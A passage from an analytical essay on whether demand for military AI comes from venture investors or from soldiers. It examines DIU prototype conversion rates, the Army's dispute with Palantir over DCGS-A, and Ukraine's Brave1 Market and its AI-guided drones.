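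Faith in technology as a way to win wars is also older. Brenes and Hartung tell its history to warn against it. In 1970, General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, believed that electronic sensors were about to change the battlefield as much as the helicopter or the tank had. In Vietnam, the enemy fooled the new surveillance system with decoys such as fake bridges. After the 1991 Gulf War, contractors and the Pentagon claimed that a single laser-guided bomb could destroy a target, but auditors found that each destroyed target had taken, on average, 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. This history is a good reason to doubt promises about AI. It also weakens the claim that venture capital is responsible for them, since military leaders were making such promises to themselves fifty years ago.

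Investors could still have strengthened an old enthusiasm or turned it toward their own products. Schwarz admits that many of the stories may be partly true and that nobody can yet verify them. If China is as dangerous as Anduril's founders think, officials with access to intelligence would probably worry about it anyway.

### Have investors succeeded?

FitzGerald reports that the Silicon Valley Defense Group's top 100 startups won $4.3 billion in awards in 2025. That is just under 1 percent of what the Pentagon commits to contracts in a year. The same companies have raised more than $118 billion from investors, so at the 2025 rate they would need 27 years to win as much in awards as they have raised.

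This is a crude test. Palantir went public in 2020, so a list of startups presumably leaves out the most successful example, and Anduril's Army contract came too late for the 2025 total. The $450 billion also pays for fuel, health care and aircraft carriers, which nobody expects an AI startup to supply. Startups' share of the Pentagon's AI spending would be more useful, but neither FitzGerald nor Schwarz gives that figure. The 1 percent is still enough to show that investors have not yet remade the defense market as a whole.

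Companies and investors seem to have had more success in changing the rules. Schwarz cites the growth of other transactions, a separate process for buying software, and a Pentagon office that can offer loans and guarantees to startups. According to González, that office exists to connect defense startups with venture capital and private equity. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that it created conflicts of interest.

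Other transactions are the largest of these changes, and their history only partly fits the argument. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO. But Congress first allowed them in 1989, and spending had already reached nearly $17 billion by 2021 after adjusting for inflation, partly because the Army used them for $3.4 billion of COVID-19 vaccine development. Spending has grown little since, although investors were most vocal in those years.

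The reform that startups wanted has also benefited the companies they hoped to replace. Ten recipients, none of them startups, received 57 percent of the money between 2021 and 2024. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon got $8.2 billion between them, and Microsoft and AstraZeneca were also among the ten. The other four were organizations that manage groups of contractors and pass most of the money on to their members. Many of those members are new to defense, but GAO could not determine how much they received.

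### Two conversion rates

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has the most detailed record of what happens to commercial products after a trial. From fiscal year 2016 to 2023 it made 450 awards for prototypes, and 62 of them, about 14 percent, led to production. DIU reports a rate of 51 percent. Both rates appear in discussions of whether startups are succeeding, and they don't conflict because they count different things.

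The 14 percent is a share of all prototype agreements, including unfinished ones, while the 51 percent is a share of projects in which at least one company had finished its prototype. A project can have several agreements, because DIU often pays rival companies to try different approaches. In one project, two companies built small underwater drones for the Navy, both finished in 2019, and one got a production contract. The success rate for that project is 50 percent when counted by agreement and 100 percent when counted by project.

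Unfinished projects also lower the 14 percent rate. A prototype is supposed to take one to two years, and DIU made 90 of its awards in fiscal year 2023, 11 percent more than the year before, according to Defense Daily. If none of the awards from those two years had reached production, excluding them would raise the rate from 14 to about 22 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from projects with several companies. Some finished prototypes may also succeed later. The Navy, for example, did not buy the underwater drone until 2023.

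The lower rate is closer to the odds for a single award, so it should matter more to an investor deciding whether to back one company. A commander should care more about how often a project led to something that went into production, which the higher rate shows. Neither rate includes companies that never got an award. For example, DIU received 132 proposals for a project to link military and commercial satellites and had made nine agreements by the end of fiscal year 2023.

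Investors have helped get their companies into trials, but trials often lead to nothing. The number of products that moved on to military users fell from 17 in fiscal year 2022 to 10 in 2023. These numbers don't support a strong version of the claim that investors succeed in creating demand. FitzGerald describes two markets, one for companies with production contracts and steady revenue and one for companies that depend on prototypes and pilots. The second group could run out of money, and investors might then leave the sector.

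However, when a prototype fails to reach production, that doesn't necessarily mean users rejected it. DIU officials told GAO that even a prototype that works can get stuck between the prototype stage and production.

### A slow buyer and a private bet

The main rival explanation is that the military needed these products and could not get them from its usual suppliers. Fortune (2025) describes more demand for drones, defenses against drones, intelligence software and munitions than traditional suppliers could meet, which left an opening for companies with private money. GAO has found that the Pentagon's normal buying methods risk delivering systems that are already obsolete, sometimes decades after work began. GAO considers DIU largely a workaround for a buying system that nobody has fixed.

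Even the workaround, DIU, is slow. It aims to make an award within 60 to 90 days, but it missed the 90-day limit in 85 percent of cases and took about 172 days on average. If investors had made the Pentagon adopt their timetable, DIU's award times should be one of the first places to see the effect. Still, 172 days is much faster than two years.

In this view, private investors help the military by taking risks with their own money. If a product is no good, nobody buys it and the investors lose their stake. The clearest example is Rebellion Defense, which Chris Lynch, a former Pentagon official, started in 2019 to make AI software for the military. Schmidt backed it, venture firms put in $150 million, and within two years investors valued it at $1 billion. Brenes and Hartung report that it gave officers tours, hired lobbyists and recruited former Pentagon employees. In 2023 it failed to win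 a contract on which it had staked its future, for software to warn troops of threats. Lynch resigned, and the investors bore the losses.

Rebellion had nearly every source of power cited in the supplier-push argument, including one of the best-connected investors in the country, and it still couldn't make the Pentagon buy. Its failure shows why a list of lobbyists and former officials can't replace evidence about a decision, though one case doesn't prove that connections are useless.

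Investors do not always lose their money when users reject the product. Early investors can sell their shares before anyone knows whether the product is any good. Uber was still losing billions when it went public, and its early backers made fortunes. An investor who sells to other investors needs only their confidence, and a contract with a high ceiling can provide that. The soldiers who use the software are also not the people who award the contracts. Rebellion failed to persuade those people, but a company that does persuade them can keep its revenue for years even if the soldiers dislike its software, particularly if the software is hard to replace.

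The military has some power over a startup because a contract helps the startup raise its next round of funding. Raymond and Berkenstock write in *Mobilize the Modern Defense Industrial Base* that young companies need conditional contracts from defense customers more than they need research money. If a military withheld such contracts until its own users had tried a product, it could have a lot of control over which companies survive. Giving them out freely reduces investors' risk without showing the military whether its users need the product.

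### From investors' success to soldiers' needs

Even if investors had succeeded completely, it wouldn't follow that AI serves them more than it serves soldiers. They might have forced the Pentagon to buy faster and so given soldiers what soldiers had wanted for years. Ruling this out would require evidence from soldiers, and Schwarz's article has very little because it is about investors, founders and senior officials.

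DIU's projects offer some evidence for both sides. Military organizations bring the unit a problem before any company makes a proposal, and they have provided more than 90 percent of the money for prototypes. In one project, the Air Force and other agencies wanted to detect interference with GPS signals. The project led to four prototypes, and officials said three were supplying data to operations in several organizations. This suggests that demand comes from within the military. But DIU looked at what companies could offer before it wrote the public description of the problem, and one of the military partners admitted that it would have struggled to judge the market alone. The money also came from organizations such as the Air Force and Cyber Command, whose headquarters may not want the same things as their operators.

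Investors can affect which military problems companies build products for, a weaker claim than the fifth premise but a better supported one. A fund that needs companies worth $3 billion will look for software that can be sold to thousands of units with the same problem. It has little reason to invest in a tool that would help forty sonar crews, however badly they need it. The military would then have many good products for widely shared problems and few for rarer ones, even if everything it bought met a real need.

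Users can also refuse what investor-backed companies offer them, at least when they have another supplier. Brenes and Hartung, who worry about the power of these companies, report that Ukrainian forces found American startups' drones expensive and unreliable and turned to Chinese ones.

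## When soldiers ask for a company's product

American soldiers in Afghanistan repeatedly asked by name for analysis software from Palantir, a venture-backed company, while their own headquarters tried to give them something else. They wanted Palantir's software mainly to help find roadside bombs. Army officials suspected that vendors had written many of the requests. If so, what looks like clear evidence of demand from soldiers could be evidence that suppliers drove the demand.

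The software, called Gotham, let an analyst search many separate databases at once and see how people, places and attacks were connected. A human still did most of the reasoning, so little of the software was AI in today's sense (Palantir's Maven contracts came later). The dispute over Gotham is still a good test of operator pull because it is much better documented than most military purchases, through leaked emails, a withdrawn test report and a court record.

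### The Army's system and its rival

The Army already had a system for this job, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army, or DCGS-A. Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin were among the companies that built it, and it became a program of record in 2005. The Army's intelligence staff, which oversaw the program, estimated in 2013 that it had cost more than $2.3 billion, according to The New Republic's *Boondoggle Goes Boom*. Palantir later put the cost at nearly $6 billion.

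Palantir pitched its software to the Army in January 2009. The Army invited the company to an evaluation, but the intelligence staff canceled it the day before without giving a reason. According to Brill's *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement* (2017), the company's advisers then suggested selling directly to combat units, in amounts too small for the Pentagon's buyers to notice. A Special Forces unit in Iraq used its discretionary budget to buy the first licenses in 2009, for less than $100,000. By the end of 2010, more than three dozen Special Forces and Marine units had the software.

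### Three early requests

Colonel Harry Tunnell, who commanded the Army's 5th Stryker Brigade, saw a demonstration of Palantir's software on his base and wanted it before the brigade left for Afghanistan in mid-2009. The company lent the brigade demonstration models for training. In August 2012, The Washington Times published details of a January 2009 memo, carrying Tunnell's name, that asked for the software. The Army said that the memo was inaccurate and unsigned, and that the first official request came on July 23, 2009. By the Army's timeline, Palantir's shipment arrived in February 2010, the brigade's eighth month in combat. A congressional aide who interviewed Tunnell said the colonel had deliberately waited to ask again from Afghanistan, because a request from there had a better chance. The date of an urgent request may therefore reflect when a commander expected it to succeed rather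 than when the problem began.

The second request came from Michael Flynn, then the top US military intelligence officer in Afghanistan. Early in 2010, Flynn had co-written an article complaining that intelligence staffs there couldn't answer basic questions about the country. The article called for "information centers" with analysts who would collect, organize and share what the military knew. Douglas Philippone, a former Army Ranger who ran Palantir's military sales, read it and decided the company had to reach Flynn. Two Palantir representatives got a meeting with him, and on July 2, Flynn sent the Pentagon an urgent request for better analysis tools.

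Brill and the company both describe this as a request for Palantir. But the passages quoted in Palantir's *Complaint* (2016), which opened its lawsuit against the Army, describe a web-based platform that could store and search large amounts of data, and they don't name a product. Flynn had noticed the problem before Palantir arrived, but the article mainly recommended organizing analysts better. The request for a software platform came after the company's visit.

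The third request came after roadside bombs killed four soldiers in Kandahar province over five days in November 2011. An intelligence analyst there emailed several software companies to ask what they had that might help. Palantir answered and sent a representative who was already in Afghanistan. The analyst told The New Republic that the team had spent about a day and a half trying to make a map with DCGS-A, and that in three hours the representative showed ten times as much information, including a pattern in the insurgents' movements.

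The 82nd Airborne Division, which ran the region, soon asked for Palantir at a cost of $2.5 million. In its memo, the division reported that problems that took several days with existing tools took a few hours with Palantir. This is weaker evidence than a proper test would provide. At least in the analyst's account, a company expert was using Palantir while soldiers struggled with DCGS-A, so some of the difference may have come from the users' skill.

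### Refusals, approvals and Congress

The Army turned down Flynn's request because it expected an upgrade of DCGS-A to do the same job. The upgrade fell behind, and in late 2011 the Army told Congress that only 115 analysts in Afghanistan were using the new tools. It also turned down the 82nd Airborne's request at first and sent more DCGS-A equipment instead. In January 2012 an Army official referred in an internal email to "our efforts to turn off" the money for the division's purchase. Representative Duncan Hunter, a California Republican and former Marine, appealed to the Army's chief of staff, General Raymond Odierno, and the division got approval at the end of February.

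At a news conference that December, generals said the Army had granted nine of 13 requests for Palantir. An Army spokesman repeated the figure in March 2013 and explained three of the refusals to The Washington Times. One unit had gone to Iraq instead, another had received a newer version of DCGS-A, and a third had too little time left in Afghanistan. An aide to Hunter replied that some of the nine had worked around the bureaucracy and that others had received the software too late. Both accounts could be true, since the Army's count of decisions didn't include the delays the aide was complaining about. Palantir later counted 28 requests by 2015.

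The Army had a serious argument for keeping one system. A brigade typically judges software by what it does during a single deployment, but the Army also needs the next brigade to be able to use the data. The Washington Times reported in December 2012 that Major General Stephen Fogarty, who led the Army's intelligence command, said that once a brigade switched to Palantir, its data was no longer fully available to other intelligence systems. Colonel Dave Pendall, a former division intelligence officer in eastern Afghanistan, said DCGS-A had met his division's requirements. According to Palantir, however, the nonprofit MITRE concluded in a 2013 slide presentation that Gotham did work with other military systems. MITRE never issued a final report.

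The best evidence that soldiers had a real problem comes from tests of DCGS-A. In November 2012 the Pentagon's testing office found that the latest version was neither effective nor suitable for operations and couldn't withstand cyberattacks. Palantir's salespeople had no part in those tests. Neither the test results nor the casualty figures in Palantir's complaint prove that the company's software was the right replacement. The complaint describes a brigade that asked for Palantir's software twice, was refused both times and came home in September 2012 with 200 casualties, but nobody has shown how many of those the software would have prevented.

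Companies promoted both systems. Palantir sent lobbyists to Congress. According to Brill, Philippone's staff often obtained copies of the units' emails to the Pentagon, and the lobbyists passed them to congressional aides. General Dynamics took talking points to Congress, arguing that Palantir offered only a small part of what DCGS-A could do. It also hired the intelligence staff's chief information officer, who had defended DCGS-A at a tense meeting with Palantir in 2011. This evidence shows that both companies had contact with officials, but not that they influenced them. Still, buying only DCGS-A wouldn't have freed the Army from suppliers' interests.

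### The withdrawn test report

Odierno ordered an evaluation in February 2012, and the Army Test and Evaluation Command issued its report on April 25. Of 100 people surveyed, 96 agreed that Palantir was effective in supporting their mission. The evaluators recommended installing more Palantir servers in Afghanistan and setting up formal training. A second version, dated May 25, left out these two recommendations, along with a passage on how Palantir could search several databases at once. In late June the command withdrew the April report, and recipients were told to destroy their copies, The Washington Times reported in July 2012.

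An inquiry ordered by Odierno cleared the Army of wrongdoing that October, according to Inside Defense. In TheBlaze's *Questions submitted to the U.S. Army from 'For the Record'* (2014), the Army said the investigating officer had concluded that the purpose was to make sure the report "properly reflected the strengths and weaknesses of Palantir," and had not blamed anyone for improperly trying to promote DCGS-A. But The Washington Times reported in November 2012 that the inquiry also described "numerous emails and phone calls" between the intelligence staff and the test command's leaders just before the withdrawal. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the office responsible for DCGS-A should not have had a say in a report on its rival.

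The April report was also less favorable to Palantir than the 96 percent suggests. The evaluators surveyed people who had used Palantir, some of whom had probably already wanted it. According to the company's complaint, at least one evaluator had instructions not to compare it with DCGS-A, although Odierno had asked for an evaluation of both. The survey therefore shows that users liked Palantir, but not how many would have preferred it to a working version of DCGS-A.

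### Did Palantir write the requests?

In July 2012, The Washington Times obtained an Army memo with talking points on urgent requests for Palantir. The Army wrote that there were several requests from the field and that "many are ghost written by commercial vendors." A member of Hunter's staff who had read the requests said they were based on Palantir's performance, not on contractors' prompting. When the newspaper asked whether "commercial vendors" meant Palantir, an Army spokesman declined to discuss the matter during an investigation.

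Brill's account partly supports the Army. Pentagon buyers complained that Palantir's salesmen were "ginning up" requests, and Brill adds that this "was often true." The admission is more credible than the same charge from a rival because Brill had read the case documents, interviewed people on both sides and come down firmly in Palantir's favor. Brill is also a friend of David Boies, whose law firm represented the company. But Brill gives no example of a request that Palantir wrote, as opposed to one it encouraged an officer to make.

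The shared wording in the requests is a better clue. The 82nd Airborne wrote in November 2011 that "solving very hard analytical problems takes several days when using existing tools." The same sentence appears in two requests from May 2012, one from a brigade of the 82nd and one from the 3rd Infantry Division. Two Special Forces officers from different groups also wrote, about two months apart, that Palantir "offers a solution that meets all of our requirements."

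Palantir could have given these units a template, but they could also have copied one another. The brigade belonged to the division that had used the sentence first, and the 3rd Infantry Division was preparing to take over the headquarters in the same region. The Army had approved the 82nd's request in February, so an officer writing a similar one in May had good reason to borrow from it. Palantir often received copies of units' emails, so it may also have passed the wording along. The repeated sentences show that the requests had a common source, which earlier drafts, or emails between company staff and the officers who signed the requests, could identify.

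The three memos are not separate measurements of how much time Palantir saved, whoever wrote the sentence they share. The 3rd Infantry Division repeated the claim that "in our experience" Palantir had cut the work to a few hours, but it was still in training and was asking for a server to practice on, so the experience may well have been the 82nd's.

### What the courts decided

In December 2015 the Army asked for bids on a second version of DCGS-A. It wanted one contractor to develop a new data system and make all the parts work together, and it would reimburse that contractor's costs. Palantir, which sold finished software at a fixed price, argued that it could not compete on these terms.

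The company relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, a 1994 law that tells agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable." Before asking for bids on a large contract, an agency must research the market. It must then use the results to determine whether a commercial product:

1. meets its requirements,
2. could meet them if someone modified the product, or
3. could meet them if the agency modified its requirements to a reasonable extent.

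The third possibility is relevant to who drives demand, because the law requires officials to consider changing what they ask for to suit what companies already sell.

Palantir first took its case to GAO, which rules on contract disputes. GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2016) rejected the protest. Palantir wanted the Army to buy a commercial platform first and hire someone else to add the rest; it did not claim in that case that a commercial product could meet every need. GAO thought the Army had good reason to make a single contractor responsible for the whole system, because if officials chose the parts themselves, the government would bear the risk that the parts didn't fit together.

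Palantir then sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which isn't bound by GAO's decisions. In October 2016 Judge Marian Blank Horn barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had complied with the 1994 law. The Federal Circuit upheld the order on appeal in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018).

The appeals judges relied heavily on the Army's own studies. One from 2014 and another from July 2015 had both favored combining commercial software with custom work. But later that month, the Army concluded in a market research report that it couldn't buy the new system as a commercial product. It listed three features it said were unavailable, but gave no analysis to support this and did not discuss whether modifying a product or the requirements would help. The judges held that the Army had not properly determined whether commercial products could meet its needs.

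No court found that soldiers needed Palantir's software or that it was better than DCGS-A. The appeals judges mentioned three requests from military units, but only as evidence that the Army knew, or should have known, about the product, and said they were "not suggesting that the Army must choose Palantir." Horn criticized the conduct of some Army personnel but declined to find that the Army had acted in bad faith. The Army could probably have built its own system lawfully if it had studied commercial products properly and still had a sound reason to build one.

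The National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Charts New Terrain in Commercial Item Contracting* (2018) calls the facts extreme and says courts would probably be less willing to intervene if an agency had documented its reasons, even imperfectly. The law also does little unless a company is willing to sue. Philippone estimated that Palantir's law firm had billed it more than $2 million by early 2017. Only an interested party, in practice a company that wants to bid, can bring this kind of case. The brigade that the Army refused twice therefore could not sue, and a court heard soldiers' complaints about DCGS-A only because a supplier stood to gain from them.

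### What became of DCGS-A

The Army kept the DCGS-A program but brought Palantir into it. In 2019 it chose Palantir over Raytheon for a DCGS-A contract potentially worth more than $800 million, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*. In July 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts into a single agreement with the company (U.S. Army, 2025).

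Palantir's product and the Army's needs had both changed by the time the company succeeded, so its success doesn't show that the early requests were justified. That success also makes the Army's continued use of the software weaker evidence of need, because a brigade may have little choice but to use it if its headquarters and neighboring units keep their data there.

### Whose demand was it?

The three early requests give different answers to the first three of the five questions.

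| | 5th Stryker Brigade, 2009 | Flynn, 2010 | 82nd Airborne, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the problem? | Unclear, because the memo came after a demonstration | Flynn, before Palantir's visit | The analysts, before they contacted any company |
| Who proposed this kind of software? | Probably Palantir | Possibly Palantir | An analyst who emailed several companies |
| Who wrote the specification? | Unclear, but the disputed memo names Palantir | Flynn's command, apparently without naming a product | The division, which asked for Palantir by name |

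The answer to the fourth question, who paid before a contract existed, is much the same in all three cases. Palantir's investors financed the software, including $2 million from the CIA's venture capital arm, which also arranged for intelligence analysts to help design it. Some government users shaped the product years before the Army's soldiers asked for it. The best evidence of continued use comes from US Special Operations Command, which has its own buying authority and signed another contract for Gotham in 2016, seven years after the first small sale in Iraq.

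The 82nd Airborne's request is a convincing case of operator pull, since an analyst with an urgent problem looked for software and wrote to more than one company. But Palantir had a representative nearby who could come immediately, which probably helps explain why the division asked for its product rather than a competitor's. The Stryker brigade's request could be supplier push. Adding up all 28 requests would hide this difference and combine units that had compared the two systems with units that had only heard good things about Palantir.

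A request written by a company can still express a real need, just as a will drafted by a lawyer expresses the client's wishes. An officer in the middle of a war may be glad to let a company representative fill in the form, and the representative probably knows better how to describe the software. But the request then can't serve as evidence of the need, because the company would have written much the same thing whether or not the need was real.

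The evidence has to come from other sources, such as earlier complaints, test results for the existing system, or details only the unit could know, like how long its analysts took to prepare a particular map. It also matters what the unit gave up. The Special Forces unit in Iraq spent its own money, whereas the Stryker brigade trained on equipment Palantir had lent it. If a request is supported by little more than a free loan and wording from a sales brochure, the Army would be right to distrust it, even if a colonel signed it.

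The Army could have settled much of the argument by giving similar units both systems, with equal training and no company staff present, and letting each unit keep the one it preferred. That would have tested both Palantir's claims and the Army's suspicions.

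## What armies at war ask for: Ukraine and Israel

The US Army never gave similar units a free choice between Palantir's software and its own, but Ukraine does something close to this with drones. More than 400 combat units there choose among rival makers' products and spend a limited budget of points on them, so their orders are unusually good evidence of what soldiers want. These units also have good reason to want AI because they are fighting a larger enemy that jams their radio links, so if operators drive demand for AI anywhere, they should do so in Ukraine.

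### How Brave1 Market works

Brave1, a defense innovation body funded by the Ukrainian state, runs an online shop called Brave1 Market. Since August 2025, units have been able to pay there with "ePoints," which they earn in combat:

1. A unit completes a mission, such as destroying a vehicle, and sends in the drone footage.
2. Brave1 checks the footage and credits the unit with points.
3. The unit chooses from more than 1,100 items and orders directly from the manufacturer.
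4. The state pays the manufacturer and oversees delivery, which takes seven days on average for goods in stock.

Under Ukraine's ePoints system, a unit gets 12 points for inflicting a casualty, 20 for immobilizing a tank and 40 for destroying one, according to Petrov in *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*. It can also earn points for reconnaissance, evacuating the wounded or sending a robot instead of people on a supply run. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year* that more than 400 units ordered $1 billion worth of equipment in the first year and received about 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic warfare devices. That averages about $2,000 an item and $2.5 million a unit.

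These orders are better evidence than the American requests for Palantir, because a unit that wastes its points on a bad drone has fewer left for a good one. Ukrainian units can also switch to a competitor the following week, so one would expect manufacturers to work to keep them as customers. A soldier who buys for one of the units told Forces News, in *Inside the military marketplace helping Ukraine to replenish its frontline more quickly*, that manufacturers will help with a problem even late at night.

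Units ordered more than 590,000 drones through Brave1 Market in the first nine months of 2026. They ordered interceptors, which attack other drones, in the largest numbers, followed by small strike drones, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Понад 590 тис БпЛА замовлено через Brave1 Market з початку року* (2026), a report in a Ukrainian computing magazine. The figures are broken down only by drone type, so they don't show how many buyers wanted AI.

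### How much the units really decide

Units choose only a small part of what Ukraine buys. The state signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). That is an average of 55.6 billion a month. Orders that units placed with points reached a record of just over 5 billion hryvnias in June, about 9 percent of that average.

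Brigades also order with ordinary budget money through a second state shop, DOT-Chain Defence. It delivered equipment worth 31.4 billion hryvnias in just under five months of 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026). The two shops share a payment system, so their totals may overlap. Units probably chose between a tenth and a fifth of the country's drones by value, depending on the overlap, but this estimate is rough because it compares deliveries with signed contracts. The share could grow, since the head of the procurement agency planned to buy 70 percent of the small strike drones through DOT-Chain, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian Official*.

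Users have some influence over the rest. Since March 2026, officials have ranked drones by their performance in combat, using data that includes units' orders. The General Staff, which directs the armed forces, uses the ranking and the units' requests to decide what to buy centrally.

The General Staff also influences what units want by changing the value of targets each month. At the values Petrov reports, four enemy casualties earn 48 points and a destroyed tank earns 40, so a unit that wants more equipment has a reason to target infantry and order drones suited to it. If the General Staff raised the tank to 100 points, the same unit might start ordering heavier warheads without being told to. The order would look like operator pull, but it would stem from the leaders' demand. Soldiers told Forces News that they don't care about their scores. That may well be true of pilots, but whoever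 orders the equipment has to care, because the points are the unit's budget.

The most successful units also have the most say in this market. In May, Brave1 awarded 914,101 points, and two units earned 18 percent of them. A brigade in a quiet sector, or one with too few drones to earn many points, has fewer to order with. The ministry has begun to guarantee some front-line units a minimum monthly supply, which should help. Shortages also make orders harder to interpret, because a unit that is short of drones may order whatever is in stock. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, estimated in October that a brigade used several hundred small strike drones a month and needed about 2,500.

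The push for some products came from Brave1 itself. Its head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна in the interview *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* that Brave1 had stopped funding areas that no longer needed early money and begun to promote technologies the market had not developed on its own. For example, many pilots were sitting next to their antennas, where enemy drones could find them. Brave1 promoted equipment that let them fly from a distant bunker, and a year later this was standard for interceptors. Here a government body acted first, as did the engineer who noticed the radar crews' false alarms, but it was responding to a danger that pilots already faced.

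### From jamming to AI guidance

An FPV ("first-person view") drone sends live video to a pilot, who steers it into a target by radio. If Russian jamming cuts the link, the pilot loses control and the drone usually misses. AI terminal guidance takes over for the last part of the flight. Janes describes one system in which the pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone locks onto it and flies into it without further steering.

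The users' need came before the product. *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (Axe, 2026) reports that developers knew they had a jamming problem and began working on AI solutions by mid-2023. Twist Robotics, a Ukrainian company, had tested a targeting algorithm even before that summer. Companies proposed AI as the answer, and soldiers then had to decide whether it was worth paying for.

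CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by a Washington think tank, contains the figures that people cite most often. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. If each drone has the same independent chance *p* of a hit, a unit will need on average 1/*p* drones for each hit, so

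cost per hit = price of one drone ÷ *p*

Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, estimated that simple AI targeting adds about $150 to the cost of a drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. The table is based on an assumed cost of $500 for a drone without AI targeting.

| Drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $500 | 10% | 10 | $5,000 |
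| Ordinary, $500 | 20% | 5 | $2,500 |
| With AI, $650 | 70% | 1.4 | $929 |
| With AI, $650 | 80% | 1.3 | $813 |
| With AI that doesn't help, $650 | 20% | 5 | $3,250 |

At these prices, a drone with AI guidance costs 1.3 times as much as an ordinary one, so guidance pays for itself if it makes a hit more than 1.3 times as likely. A unit that hits with 15 percent of its ordinary drones would only need to reach 20 percent. If the reported hit rates are anywhere near correct, soldiers can see that guidance is well worth its price without suppliers persuading them.

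These rates may be too high, however. CSIS based its study on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and the manufacturers profit from a high number. A "hit" could also mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but that fits only the top of the original range, since going from 10 to 70 percent would be a sevenfold increase. DroneXL (2026) reports a similar rate, over 70 percent, for the Bumblebee, a drone from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, but that number comes from a sales pamphlet.

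Pilots' accounts are less precise but harder to dismiss. A Ukrainian pilot who hit what looked like a tank about 20 kilometers away told The Gaze there was "absolutely no way" to reach it without AI guidance.

### Soldiers rejected it, then came back

Ukrainian units first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, according to Viktor Sakharchuk, the chief executive of Twist Robotics. By June they had lost interest. Sakharchuk blamed a company that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. He sells a competing product, so this explanation suits him, but Euromaidan Press also reports that soldiers who had paid for upgrades saw them perform badly and didn't want to pay again. Some decided that the money was better spent on another drone. This is good evidence that users had a choice and did not buy whatever a company offered, even though they had a real need.

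In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Its report, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who still called the technology "raw" after almost two years of tests. The manufacturer's FPV cameras couldn't recognize a target 500 meters away, whereas CSIS had reported an average range of one kilometer in combat. In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year.

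By contrast, reports from a year later describe large-scale use of AI targeting. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), Axe dates this to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range "middle-strike" drones. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, describes mass attacks on Russian supply convoys with drones that jamming can't stop. A defense source in Rozouvan (2026), *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, says Ukraine used more than 10,000 American-made Hornet drones in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance.

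These findings don't really conflict, because the technology improved and spread first to the jobs it did best. Even the skeptical manufacturer cited by ISW reported that guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. A truck on an open highway is much easier to recognize than a soldier in a forest. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian drone officer complained that AI still missed many tanks that people could see. The Hornet figure counts drones, not hits. RSIS cites 130 strikes on supply vehicles that analysts identified in May 2026. The two numbers can't be combined into a hit rate because they cover different months and targets.

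### The cable as a rival

Fiber-optic drones offer another solution to jamming, one that uses no AI. Each drone unrolls a thin cable as it flies, as wire-guided weapons have done for decades, so the pilot keeps full control however strong the jamming is. Russia began using these drones widely in mid-2024. According to ISW, both sides turned to them after having trouble with machine vision, and a Ukrainian company commander said integrating them was the current priority. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee and now runs a technology company, called fiber "far more effective" than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations.

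Fiber-optic cable and AI guidance can both help a drone hit its target despite jamming, so the choice between them is a good test of demand for AI. In 2024 and 2025, many soldiers chose cable over AI, which suggests that they wanted a drone that worked despite jamming and didn't much care how it did so. By April 2026, 32 percent of Ukraine's drones used fiber, according to *Winning* (2026), from the military news site StrategyPage, which gives no source for the figure.

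The cable can be many kilometers long, but the Hornet flies more than 200, and no drone that small could carry so much cable. At that distance AI has far less competition, which probably helps explain why it spread so quickly among middle-strike drones. Autonomy could also let one pilot direct several strikes at once, which a cable can't do. Because Ukraine is short of soldiers, this may eventually create demand for AI that better radio links or cheaper fiber wouldn't satisfy.

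The price of substitutes also affects demand for AI guidance. Optical fiber became much more expensive worldwide in 2026, and Ukraine's government had to adjust its contracts for fiber-optic drones to keep them coming. Higher fiber prices should shift the demand curve for AI guidance, with buyers wanting more of it at any given price, even if Russian jamming didn't increase and AI companies did no lobbying. That shift would qualify as demand pull under Mowery and Rosenberg's test, though the cause would be the price of fiber.

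Investors seem to have preferred AI for reasons that don't matter to a drone pilot. KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, reports that Ukrainian defense technology companies attracted about $129 million in 2025, and that the largest investments went to AI and software. Investors considered these less risky than hardware and less subject to export restrictions. Meanwhile, the institute describes the rapid spread of fiber-optic FPV drones as a defining trend of the market that year. But $129 million is only about 2 percent of the $6.8 billion market for drones, ground robots and electronic warfare, so investors' preferences can't have driven much of Ukraine's demand.

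### Western startups at the front

The war in Ukraine gave Western defense startups a chance to show that soldiers wanted their products. Most early results were poor. A Ukrainian minister wrote in November 2024 that 96 percent of the million drones that had reached the front that year were made in Ukraine.

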